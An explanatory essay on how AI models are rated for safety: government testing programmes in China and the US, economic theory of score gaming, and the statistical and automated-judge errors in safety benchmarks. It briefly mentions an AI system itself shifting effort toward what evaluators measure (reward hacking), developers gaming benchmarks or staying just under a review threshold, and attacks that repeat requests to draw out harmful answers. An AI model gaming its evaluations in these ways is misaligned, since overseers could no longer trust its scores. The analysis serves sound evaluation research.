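China has the most exact pass mark. Companies that offer a generative AI service to the Chinese public must file it with the authorities after a security assessment. The 2024 technical document behind that assessment requires acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of test questions. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The authorities publish a list of the services that have completed the filing, but not their scores. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry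 ministry, comes closer to grading models, having awarded them numbered levels for conformity with its standards. Companies advertise the levels they get, so a company with a low level has good reason not to disclose it.

| Place | Official activity | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| India | Voluntary fairness standard with a score | The method, but apparently no ratings of widely used models |
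| European Union | Legal duties and conformity checks | Whether a high-risk product has a CE mark |
| United Kingdom | Government testing | Selected findings |
| China | Compulsory filing with a pass mark, and levels from a state institute | A list of filed services, and the levels that companies advertise |
| Singapore | Toolkit for companies' own tests | What the company chooses to publish |
| South Korea | Voluntary certification | Which products passed |
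| United States | Leaderboard, testing centre and classified framework | Leaderboard scores and some of the centre's reports |

Official testers cooperate on methods. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a network of institutes from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US completed its first guidance on good practice in July. If countries published their results, shared methods would make it easier for them to rely on each other's.

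### An American leaderboard with unseen data

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, launched its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July 2026. The programme's road map sets out two ways to take part (NIST, 2026). A data provider, such as a university laboratory, provides an original dataset that others cannot access, together with a task to perform on it. A model provider submits a model. NIST tests the model on the data in a closed environment and shows how it compares with other models on the same task.

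The laboratory learns which models do well on its own problem without running an evaluation. The developer gets a comparison it could not easily produce alone, and contamination cannot have distorted the results.

NIST keeps its test data hidden but plans to publish the results. For each eligible model, it would list the name, dataset, task, metric and score, with a measure of uncertainty. The uncertainty helps buyers judge close scores. If Heron, the imaginary chat model, scores 81% and a rival scores 83%, and each figure could be off by three points, the gap is weak evidence that the rival is better.

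NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists only three initial tasks, all image analysis, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. At launch, NIST had results from only one model, so the leaderboard could not yet rank models. The agency hopes to reach hundreds of tasks over four phases but has given no dates. NIST's *FAQs* say that results on so few tasks should not be expected to carry over to new ones, and that a score is not an endorsement. None of the first tasks tests whether a model would help a criminal. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects to do badly can stay out.

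### The testing centre and its reports

A different part of NIST tests models for danger. It began as the AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest change follows President Trump's order of 29 September 2026, which replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

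According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that could threaten national security, particularly in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign systems for security weaknesses, hidden behaviour and foreign influence.

In June 2026 administration officials reportedly directed the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays this from a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources. The Commerce Department had already taken down a web page about its agreements to test unreleased models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department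 deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI*.

But the centre did publish again within weeks. CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, concludes that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The centre rated its overall ability on a par with that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability on a par with that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written with the British institute, followed two weeks later. It compares another Chinese model with several others on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

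So the halt was either temporary or narrower than the first accounts implied. Both July reports are about Chinese models, which would fit a rule that protects only American ones, though two reports are too few to establish that. The GLM-5.2 report includes American models only for comparison. Readers can learn from it roughly how good Opus 4.6 is at hacking compared with a Chinese rival, but much less than they would from a full assessment of Opus 4.6.

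Politicians from both parties objected to the halt. In a letter of 30 June, the office of Republican Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House to let the centre publish its research where possible, arguing that good public research helps American developers of models and benchmarks compete. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to the Commerce Department in August to ask why the centre had been unable to publish its assessments. He also complained that the centre refused to release findings on how Chinese models manipulate content, which suggests that it was holding back some material on Chinese models too.

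Some results now reach the public through a private partner. In October the company Scale AI released DualChem, the first benchmark from the partnership it began with CAISSI in February 2025. It has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) gives the company's results for about 30 advanced models. The models were right about half the time on average, and the best were right about 67% of the time. The researchers expected models to refuse more often when a question offered little benefit and much risk, but found no such pattern. Even when models identified a question as potentially dangerous, they mostly answered it.

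These figures describe the field as a whole, so they would not help a chemical company choose between Heron and its rivals. They are also hard to turn into a grade, because a model with higher accuracy on DualChem knows more chemistry, which makes it a better tutor for students but also more useful to someone who wants to poison people.

CAISSI also continues to publish advice on testing. NIST is inviting comments until 22 February 2027 on its draft guide to measuring uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. Private raters can use that advice even if they never see the centre's own scores.

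### The secret framework and the lawsuit

Executive Order 14409, the order behind the June halt, also created a separate, more secretive process. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), it directs security agencies to build a classified way to measure models' hacking ability. A model that reaches a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks its developer for up to 30 days of access before the model is first released to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure.

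This is a rating with two grades, covered and not covered, and outsiders see neither the threshold nor the test. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation objects that this leaves outsiders unable to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, check the assessments, and that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The agencies would still make the final decision.

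The White House announced on 3 August that its voluntary AI testing framework was complete. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) noted that the White House had not disclosed the metrics or a starting date. Officials went through the framework the next day with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details, which leaves researchers and American allies without them.

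Participation is voluntary, and the order says that it creates no licensing requirement, but a developer might still hesitate to refuse. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market in June by subjecting them to export controls, and allowed them back after work on their security. Buyers may lose access to a product because of official concerns even if they never hear of an official test.

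Protect Democracy, a non-profit, asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles the public to request government records. It sued them on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) seeks the framework's text, the names of the participants, the terms of their participation and the legal authority for the programme. The group asked for a quick response because new models were going through the review while the public waited.

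The government handed over 132 pages within two weeks of the suit. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, thought the pages revealed the framework only "very partly". The two sides reached an agreement in September. But the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

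### Outside auditors and a common hazard scale

The White House has a second voluntary arrangement, the Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. Reuters reported on 3 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before they know exactly what the auditors will check.

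An audit can serve customers as a rating only if the auditor's opinion and the standard behind it are published. If Larch, Heron's developer, hires a firm that inspects everything but reports only to Larch's board, customers learn only that Larch has an auditor. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the related problem of how to ensure that outside evaluators produce useful results once companies have let them in.

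A congressional proposal of November 2026, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, would have NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies set common hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would have to test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to models and facilities, and check that the safeguards match the risk.

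The proposal bases its scale on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels that American health authorities set for laboratories. Biosafety levels indicate both danger and the precautions taken against it, though they are easy to misread as marks for quality. A laboratory at level 4 handles the most dangerous germs under the strictest precautions. Similarly, a high hazard level for Heron would mean that it could do great harm if Larch failed to protect it, not that Larch had failed. A buyer would also need to know whether the examiners were satisfied.

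The proposal requires the agencies to publish the scale, but not each model's level or the examiners' findings, so Congress could adopt the whole proposal and the public might still have no ratings. It would still be more open than the NSA's classified threshold, because developers, researchers and courts could read the rules.

### The case for secrecy and the case for publication

Few people in this dispute want the test questions made public. Max Fenkell, Scale AI's head of policy, told FedScoop that DualChem relies on held-out data to guard against contamination. AITE does the same, but its scores are public, so protecting the questions does not require withholding the scores.

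The administration has gone further and withheld the rules. It has not fully explained why, and Forlini could not establish whether its reasons involved national security or a wish to avoid outside experts. The best argument for secrecy, made by The Next Web, is that a sophisticated adversary could learn from published criteria what the government does and doesn't check. A developer that knew the threshold for the 30-day review could also game it by tuning its model to score just below.

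That argument is a strong reason to withhold the details of a hacking test, but a weak reason to withhold much of what the critics have asked for. A foreign spy would gain little from knowing the programme's legal basis or terms of participation. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) calls for such facts to be disclosed because the executive branch is in effect choosing which companies may release products, and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress. It accuses the administration of having retaliated against AI companies before. Secret rules would make it hard to detect favouritism, and hard for an honest official to disprove an accusation of it.

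More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right signed a letter to the president on 9 September calling for openness, which Semafor first reported. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, led it with the Center for Democracy and Technology. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) expresses appreciation for the effort to make AI safe but says the framework must be public. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objects to the combination of "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

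The hardest decision is whether and when to publish results. Suppose CAISSI discovers that Heron can guide a beginner through an attack on a hospital's network. Publishing this immediately would warn hospitals, but criminals would also learn which model to use. Software researchers often tell the manufacturer about a flaw first and the public after it is fixed. A testing centre could do the same, with a deadline so that Larch could not delay publication forever. A deadline would help little with a downloadable model, because the developer cannot fix the copies that people already have. But anyone can test such a model, so an official report would give away less.

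Some federal officials have questioned whether the government should hold unreleased models at all, since foreign spies might try to steal them. This risk is a reason for tight security, or for testing on the developer's premises, whether or not the government later publishes a score.

Financial auditors handle sensitive evidence by reading a company's confidential accounts and publishing only an opinion on whether they are sound. An official tester could likewise keep its questions and Heron's specific weaknesses private, while publishing which version it tested, which kinds of harm it covered and whether Larch's safeguards met the standard. Buyers would have to trust the tester's judgement, so the Federation's objection to letting the NSA director both set and apply the standard matters even to people who accept that much of the evidence must stay secret.

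## What economic theory predicts when developers can act on their own score

A developer can respond to a rating by improving its model, by raising its score without improving the model, or both. Economists have long studied the same choice among teachers, builders and borrowers. Their work helps predict whether a published score will remain informative after developers react to it.

### Four ways a score can come apart from its goal

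Goodhart's law covers several different faults, and they need different remedies. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four.

Regressional Goodhart happens because every score contains some luck. Suppose a model's score is its true quality plus a random error, both follow a bell curve, and the error has a quarter of the variance (a measure of spread) that quality has. On average, only 80% of a model's lead is then real, so a model that scores 10 points above the average is probably about 8 points better. The top model in a ranking has usually been lucky as well as good. This happens even without cheating, though a developer can add to the luck by testing many versions and publishing the best. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, since a statistician can shrink high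 scores toward the average. A rater can also reduce the error by using more prompts.

Extremal Goodhart happens when a score that tracks quality among ordinary models stops tracking it at very high values. Among models that refuse between 60% and 95% of harmful requests, a higher refusal rate may well indicate better judgement. Above 99%, the easiest way to gain another fraction of a point may be to refuse anything that mentions drugs, including a nurse's question about a safe dose. Raters find this hard to anticipate because the models they studied when designing the test did not score that high.

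In causal Goodhart, the rater's own action breaks the link between a measure and the quality it is meant to indicate. Suppose careful developers tend to publish long safety frameworks, so length is a fair sign of care. If the rater gives every developer a detailed template, all the frameworks become long and length no longer indicates care. SaferAI's help with G42's framework could have had a small effect of this kind, if it improved the document more than the practices behind it.

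Adversarial Goodhart requires somebody whose goals differ from the rater's. Larch, the imaginary developer of the chat model Heron, would fit that description if it trained Heron only on the laboratory's wording. Sometimes the reward itself creates the motive, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect. In a story that may not be true, British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people began to breed them. Similarly, a rater who gave credit for every fault a developer found and fixed could reward a developer for leaving easy faults in its early versions.

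El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the score higher eventually becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it makes the true goal worse. They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between score and goal occur (the tail of the gap distribution). By this reasoning, a rater should worry more about one trick that yields a perfect score, such as copying AILuminate's secret evaluator and using it to filter a model's answers, than about twenty tricks worth half a point each.

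### When measured work crowds out the rest

Contracts for home remodelling seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, even though punctuality is easy to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain that such a bonus would lead the builder to put less effort into courtesy and care, which the householder cannot easily measure.

In the model, the builder finds an hour spent on speed no harder than an hour spent on care, and willingly works a certain number of hours for a fixed wage. With no reason to prefer either, the builder divides those hours as the householder wishes. Any bonus for speed, however small, leads the builder to move all the hours from care to speed. If a job done without any care is worthless, the householder does best to offer no bonus, even when speed can be measured perfectly.

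Suppose Larch would employ ten safety engineers regardless of its grade. Four work on refusals, which the laboratory tests, and six work on the accuracy of medical advice, which it doesn't. A large customer then starts to pay more for models with better grades. All ten engineers move to refusals, and Larch hires three more because their work now brings in revenue. The safety team has grown by 30% and Larch's grade has gone up, but nobody is working on the accuracy of medical advice.

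This extreme result requires the two kinds of work to compete for the same effort, hour for hour. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general formula. If the rater measures the first task perfectly and cannot measure the second, and both get some effort, the best reward for the first is

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of doing a little more of the measured task and the unmeasured task. C₂₂ is how fast the unmeasured task gets harder as the developer does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much harder it gets when the developer does more of the measured task. Suppose B₁ and B₂ are 1 and C₂₂ is 2. If the tasks don't affect each other, C₁₂ is 0 and the best reward for the measured task is 1. If they compete and C₁₂ is 1, the best reward falls to 0.5. If they help each other and C₁₂ is −1, it rises to 1.5, and rewarding the measured task then increases the unmeasured one as well.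 This could happen if Larch's work on refusals produced a tool that also caught wrong doses. If the tasks compete (C₁₂ is 1) and the unmeasured one is three times as valuable (B₂ is 3), the best reward is −0.5, so the customer should pay Larch less for a higher score.

A developer can also keep doing unmeasured work if it has its own reasons to. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of fast-food chains, where franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus. A franchisee who neglects the restaurant to chase sales loses the value of the business, so a strong reward for sales does little harm. By the same logic, Larch will keep working to stop Heron from inventing refund policies even if no rater checks, because customers would leave. The danger is greatest for harms that no rater measures and that fall on outsiders.

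The advice to pay no bonus is hard to apply to public ratings, because a rater can't stop customers and investors from rewarding a high score. It can only choose what to measure and how much each item counts. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) adapts the multitask model to that choice. In its model, the best weight for a single item is the item's social value multiplied by x/(x + rs), where x is how easily developers can improve on the item, s is how much results vary by chance, and r is how much developers dislike risk. If x and rs are equal, the best weight is half the item's social value.

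Haupt and colleagues then examined the items in OLMES, a collection of standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The cheapest way to raise the score was supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) for about half the items, reinforcement learning for a third, and more pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) for 14%. A plain average would therefore steer developers toward whatever fine-tuning can improve. The experiment used small models. It also based its measure of social value on a survey of what 1,500 workers want from AI, so its weights would not suit a safety rating.

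The AI model itself could be the party that shifts its effort. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) gives the AI system the builder's role, on the grounds that evaluations of the system cover only part of what its designers want.

### Why higher stakes make a score less informative

Developers differ in how well they can raise a score without improving the model, and this difference matters more as the rewards grow. Frankel and Kartik (2019) show in *Muddled Information* that when stakes are higher, people's actions reveal more about their skill at gaming and less about what they would have done without the incentive.

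In a simple version, a model's score is its true quality plus β times its developer's gaming skill, where β stands for the stakes. Suppose quality and skill are independent, with variances of 1 and 0.25. The variance of the score is then 1 + 0.25β², and quality accounts for 1/(1 + 0.25β²) of it.

| Stakes (β) | Variance from quality | Variance from gaming | Share from quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
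| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.2 |

At stakes of 4, differences between models' scores mostly reflect their developers' skill at taking the test. Suppose Heron has a quality of 1.0 and its developer, Larch, has no gaming skill, while a rival model has a quality of 0.5 and a developer with a skill of 0.4. Heron leads by 1.0 to 0.9 at stakes of 1 but loses by 1.0 to 1.3 at stakes of 2, although neither model has changed. If both developers had the same skill, gaming would raise both scores equally and Heron would stay ahead at any stakes.

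In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), the stakes depend on how much weight a decision-maker gives the score. Suppose a government agency divides its AI budget according to its estimate of each model's quality, which it bases partly on the score. If score and quality matched exactly before any money depended on the score, a naive agency would use that old data and choose a weight of 1. Developers would then start gaming the score, so the agency would find that high scores overstate quality and reduce the weight. If it kept re-estimating, it would settle at about 0.85, where the weight fits the data that developers produce in response to it. But the weight that gives the most accurate estimates is lower still, at about 0.77.

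| Weight on the score | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the score) | 1.00 |
| 0.77 (best) | 0.141 |
| 0.85 (after repeated re-estimation) | 0.152 |
| 1 (naive forecast) | 0.250 |

(The errors assume that the agency corrects for the average amount of gaming.)

A weight of 0.85 makes the best use of the data the agency has, so lowering it slightly barely reduces accuracy. But even a small cut in the weight reduces gaming, which improves the data. The agency gains overall until the weight reaches 0.77.

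The agency would have to commit to the weight of 0.77, because once developers have responded to it, the new data will justify about 0.87. A small company choosing a chatbot has no reason to keep to the lower weight, because its choice barely affects how much developers game the score. The advice is therefore mainly for governments, large marketplaces and raters that build composite scores. Frankel and Kartik suggest reducing the weight most on whatever is easiest to manipulate. For an AI rating, that probably means giving policy documents, which are easy to rewrite, less weight than hidden tests.

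This calculation uses Frankel and Kartik's assumptions that the agency wants only accurate estimates and that effort spent on the score produces nothing useful. If rewards also lead developers to make better models, a lower weight means a smaller reward and less improvement. An agency that cares about this might reasonably choose a weight above 0.77.

### Why a rater might publish coarse grades

Many certifiers measure quality precisely but publish only a pass or a broad grade. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) shows that coarse grading can give the public more information, because it leads more firms to take part.

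In their main example, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each firm knows its own quality, certification is voluntary, and applying takes a fixed amount of time and effort, say 0.4 on the same scale. If the certifier publishes exact scores, a firm with a quality of 0.7 would get 0.7 minus 0.4, or 0.3, by applying. It does better by staying out, because the public assumes that an uncertified firm has the average quality of all uncertified firms, which works out at 0.4. Only firms above 0.8 apply, and the public learns little about the rest.

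If the certifier instead publishes only a pass for any score above 0.5, the public values a firm that passed at 0.75 and an uncertified one at 0.25. Passing is therefore worth 0.5, which is more than the cost, so every firm in the top half applies. An "honors" scheme does better still by giving a plain pass between 0.4 and 0.8 and an exact score above that.

| Scheme, at a cost of 0.4 | Firms that apply | Average squared error |
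|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | Top 20% | 0.043 |
| Pass or fail | Top 50% | 0.021 |
| Honors | Top 60% | 0.011 |

If applying costs only 0.1, most firms apply even for exact scores, and exact scores are far more informative than a pass or fail. The honors scheme still has a small advantage. Coarse grades therefore help when certification is voluntary and costly. A rater that can test a product without the maker's consent, or a government that can compel participation, should publish the exact score. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found this pattern among environmental labels in rich countries. Only 5 of 174 voluntary labels gave exact scores or more than a few levels, while all 5 compulsory labels gave fine or exact grades.

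The Future of Life Institute publishes its scores with decimals. Hiding them would not increase participation, because it grades companies whether or not they cooperate. MLCommons has a better reason to use broad grades, of which AILuminate has five, because some developers have refused to appear in its results. India's fairness standard is voluntary and produces an exact score, and the theory predicts that this combination will deter mediocre applicants. This might help to explain why no ratings under the standard appear to have been published, though it was also not designed for chatbots.

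Coarse grades might also make a rater harder to corrupt. Pollrich and Wagner (2013), in *Informational opacity and honest certification*, argue that less precise disclosure limits the bribes a firm can usefully offer a certifier. This is relevant to raters that take money from the companies they grade. In the paper's model, however, a certifier that cares enough about future business can disclose everything and stay honest, because the risk of losing its reputation deters it from taking bribes.

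### Why developers stop just past the line

Harbaugh and Rasmusen treat quality as fixed. When developers can change their scores, a threshold gives them a reason to reach it but not to go further. Heron has 60 forbidden answers and needs fewer than 20 for an A. If removing each one costs Larch $10,000 and an A is worth $500,000, Larch will remove 41 for $410,000 and stop at 19, because removing another would cost $10,000 and earn nothing.

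A rival whose model gives 80 forbidden answers would have to spend $610,000 to reach 19, so it does nothing. If every developer faced these costs, the laboratory would find many models at 19 and none between 20 and 68. The grade would have made some models much safer, but it would not have improved the worst ones or given developers of the best ones a reason to improve them. Finer grades would spread the incentive more evenly, though models would also cluster at each new cutoff.

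If some developers pass only by gaming, the rater can raise the cut-off. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) assumes that people raise a test score only as far as they need to, and concludes that a rater should always set the cut-off at or above the true standard. Suppose a model deserves to pass at 70 points and developers can fake up to 8. With a cut-off of 78, every model that passes is truly worth at least 70. But a model worth 74, which deserves to pass, will fail unless its developer fakes 4 points.

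In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), each party chooses between manipulation, real improvement and doing nothing, depending on how far below the passing threshold it starts. Some parties choose an easier manipulation that might fail over an improvement that would certainly let them pass, so a rater that wants real improvement has to make manipulation riskier or harder.

### Whether the assumptions fit AI developers

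The builder in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model has no rivals, whereas a few large AI developers watch one another closely. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models developers that spend money on several abilities to win head-to-head comparisons. With the usual formula for such contests, raising a model's strength by 0.1 adds about 2.5 percentage points to its chance of beating an equal rival, but less than half a percentage point against a rival that is 3 units weaker. Small gains are therefore worth most when the leaders are close together, and this presumably applies to gaming as much as to real improvement.

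The leaders do seem to be getting closer. Raman and colleagues studied data from LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. The top of the rankings became more crowded. Developers improved most where they lagged but kept their particular strengths, and usage spread across more developers. So competition on a shared leaderboard did not make the AI models interchangeable, although a simple reading of the multitask model might suggest that it would.

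Developers also probably differ in how well they can game a score. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that OpenAI funded the creation of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and that the partnership stayed secret until the release of OpenAI's o3 model. It also reports that only a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on the problems. This is evidence that developers have unequal opportunities to game a score, but it doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) compares training on a leaderboard's datasets to bribing voters in an election. In the worst case, no efficient method can find the smallest set of datasets a developer would need to train on. But the paper calculates the exact number needed for particular leaderboards, and a well-funded developer could presumably do the same.

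How well the score reflects quality also depends on whether the developers with the best models are the most skilled at gaming. In the example with stakes of 2, the score explained half of the variance in quality. It would explain 75% if quality and gaming skill had a correlation of 0.5, but only 25% if the correlation were −0.5. A positive correlation is plausible if engineering skill helps with both, and a negative one if developers that neglect safety put their effort into appearances. Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for AI developers.

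The rewards for a high score are the least certain part of these economic models. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* cites evidence that leaderboard rank correlates with commercial adoption, but better AI models would sell more even if nobody read leaderboards. The rewards for a good safety grade are probably smaller, since few purchasers or laws yet depend on one. If those rewards are close to zero, all these economic models predict that a safety rating will cause little gaming and little improvement.

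*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines results from about 40 benchmarks into one scale of ability. As a precaution, it favoured models that were not heavily optimised for a particular benchmark, since such optimisation could make a model's estimate unrepresentative. This does not show how common such optimisation is.

### Which findings would confirm or refute the predictions

AILuminate is a good test of the multitask prediction because it scores medical advice on its disclaimer and not on its accuracy. If developers respond to the grade, and work on disclaimers takes effort away from work on accuracy, disclaimers should become more common while accuracy stalls or improves more slowly than before. If accuracy improves faster after the rating begins, the two kinds of work probably help each other. Researchers would need figures from before the rating, because slow improvement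 afterward could just mean that accuracy is harder to improve.

Researchers could test the prediction about stakes by comparing public scores with results on new, private questions, before and after a large purchaser starts to require a grade. The theory predicts that the two will match less closely afterward. But the match would also weaken if the models became more alike in quality. At stakes of 1, cutting the variance of quality from 1 to 0.25 lowers its share of the variance in scores from 0.8 to 0.5, with no increase in gaming. Since the leading models are converging, a weaker match would not prove gaming unless researchers also measured how much the models differ in quality.

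Crowding at thresholds will be hard to detect in lists of nine companies or fifteen models. The evidence is clearer for hospitals, cars and restaurants, which raters grade in large numbers. For AI, researchers could track individual developers to see whether they keep reducing forbidden answers after they reach a higher grade. A developer that continues well past the threshold, with no further grade in reach, must have a reason other than the rating.

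## Measurement studies: what a rating can and cannot capture

Economists can assume that a score equals quality plus some error, but raters have to find out how large the error is and whether the rest of the score reflects the quality they meant to measure. A rating is reliable if the rater would get nearly the same result with new prompts, another judge or another run. It has construct validity if the result reflects the property it is named for. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 conference articles on language models, warns that a high score on a test with low validity may be irrelevant or even misleading. For example, a model that refuses every request would get the same perfect refusal score each time, so the score would be extremely reliable, but it would not measure the model's judgement.

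### How far a grade can move by chance

Suppose Heron, the imaginary chat model, gives a forbidden answer to 10 of the 1,000 prompts in one hazard category, a violation rate of 1%. Another 1,000 prompts of the same kind might have produced 7 violations, or 14. The standard error measures this variation:

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.01 × 0.99/1,000) ≈ 0.003

The standard error is about 0.3 percentage points. A range of two standard errors either side of the measured rate runs from roughly 0.4% to 1.6%, and a range calculated this way would contain the true rate in about 95% of such tests. With a reference rate of 1%, Heron's true rate could fall in AILuminate's Very Good, Good or Fair band.

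The reference rate has its own error. If the reference model also broke the rules 10 times in 1,000, and the two errors were independent, the true ratio between the models could be from about 0.4 to 2.4. Giving both models the same prompts narrows this range, because a set of prompts that is unusually hard for one model is often hard for the other.

The overall grade is much steadier because it uses 12,000 prompts, which reduces the standard error to 0.09 points and narrows the range to about 0.8% to 1.2%. A buyer who checks the separate weapons grade gets more relevant information, but with an error about three and a half times as large. Halving the error takes four times as many prompts.

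Small tests can easily miss rare violations. One of the five benchmarks that Kaiyom and colleagues combined has only 100 prompts, and a model with a true violation rate of 1% would get a perfect score on a test of that length 37% of the time. Another, a test of social bias called BBQ, has 58,492 questions, but its makers generated them from templates. Many are close variants of each other, so the test is less precise than one with that many independent questions.

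How much of this error matters depends on what the rater claims. NIST's *New Report*, from February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a science test, some pairs of models could differ clearly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population. Buyers nearly always care about the wider population, since their users won't ask the benchmark's exact questions.

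A model can also answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, because it chooses its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested fairly small models and found that the decision to refuse or comply flipped 7.8% of the time at temperature 0 and 19.4% of the time at temperature 1. A single run matched the verdict from repeated runs 92.5% of the time.

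The 0.3 points already include most of this variation, so a rater who asks each prompt once shouldn't simply add it on top. Repeated runs can show where Heron's ten violations come from. If Heron always fails the same 10 prompts, a second run will again give 10. If it has a one-in-ten chance of failing each of 100 prompts, a second run could easily give 5 or 15, and Larch, its developer, has a wider fault to fix. The formula doesn't cover changes that affect thousands of answers at once, such as a new default temperature.

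Choosing prompts well can partly replace using more of them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had a computer choose each question based on the model's earlier answers, and about ten questions were enough to estimate the full score on several safety benchmarks. The shorter test is cheaper to run, but it keeps any validity problems the full one had.

### Errors by automated judges

Ghosh and colleagues consider mistakes by the automated evaluator the largest source of error in AILuminate. Adding prompts doesn't reduce this error, because the evaluator keeps making the same kinds of mistake. Suppose an evaluator catches 95% of real violations but also flags 2% of harmless answers. If Heron's true violation rate is 1%, its measured rate is 2.93%, of which 0.95% comes from real violations and 1.98% from false alarms, so about two thirds of the answers counted as violations are harmless.

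A rival model with a true rate of 0.5% would have a measured rate of 2.47%. Heron's true rate is twice as high, but its measured rate is only 1.2 times as high. Dividing by a reference score can't correct this, because false alarms have already brought the models' scores closer together. On AILuminate's scale, false alarms move the ratio closer to 1, and so closer to a grade of Good.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Labels*, compared several kinds of judge with human labels on 236 answers.

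| Judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Trained safety classifiers | 69% to 87% |
| General models with one generic instruction | 81% to 87% |
| General models with a written rubric for each prompt | 89% to 95% |

The rubrics clearly helped. However, the team was testing its own method, and the best judge was the model that had written the rubrics. Agreement of 95% still means one mistake in 20, whereas a very safe model might break the rules less than once in 100 answers. Judges may do better on an ordinary safety test, where most answers are plain refusals. A rater can find out whether they do only by having people check a sample of answers from its own test, including ones the judge passed.

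Automated judges do worst on answers to attacks. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 answers that attacks had drawn from four models and that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. They considered 5,205 of them harmless. Other automated judges tested on the same answers did only slightly better than chance on average. Because the sample contained only flagged answers, these figures don't apply to ordinary answers, but they cast doubt on published success rates for attacks. One popular attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, so its recorded successes include the judge's false alarms along with any real successes.

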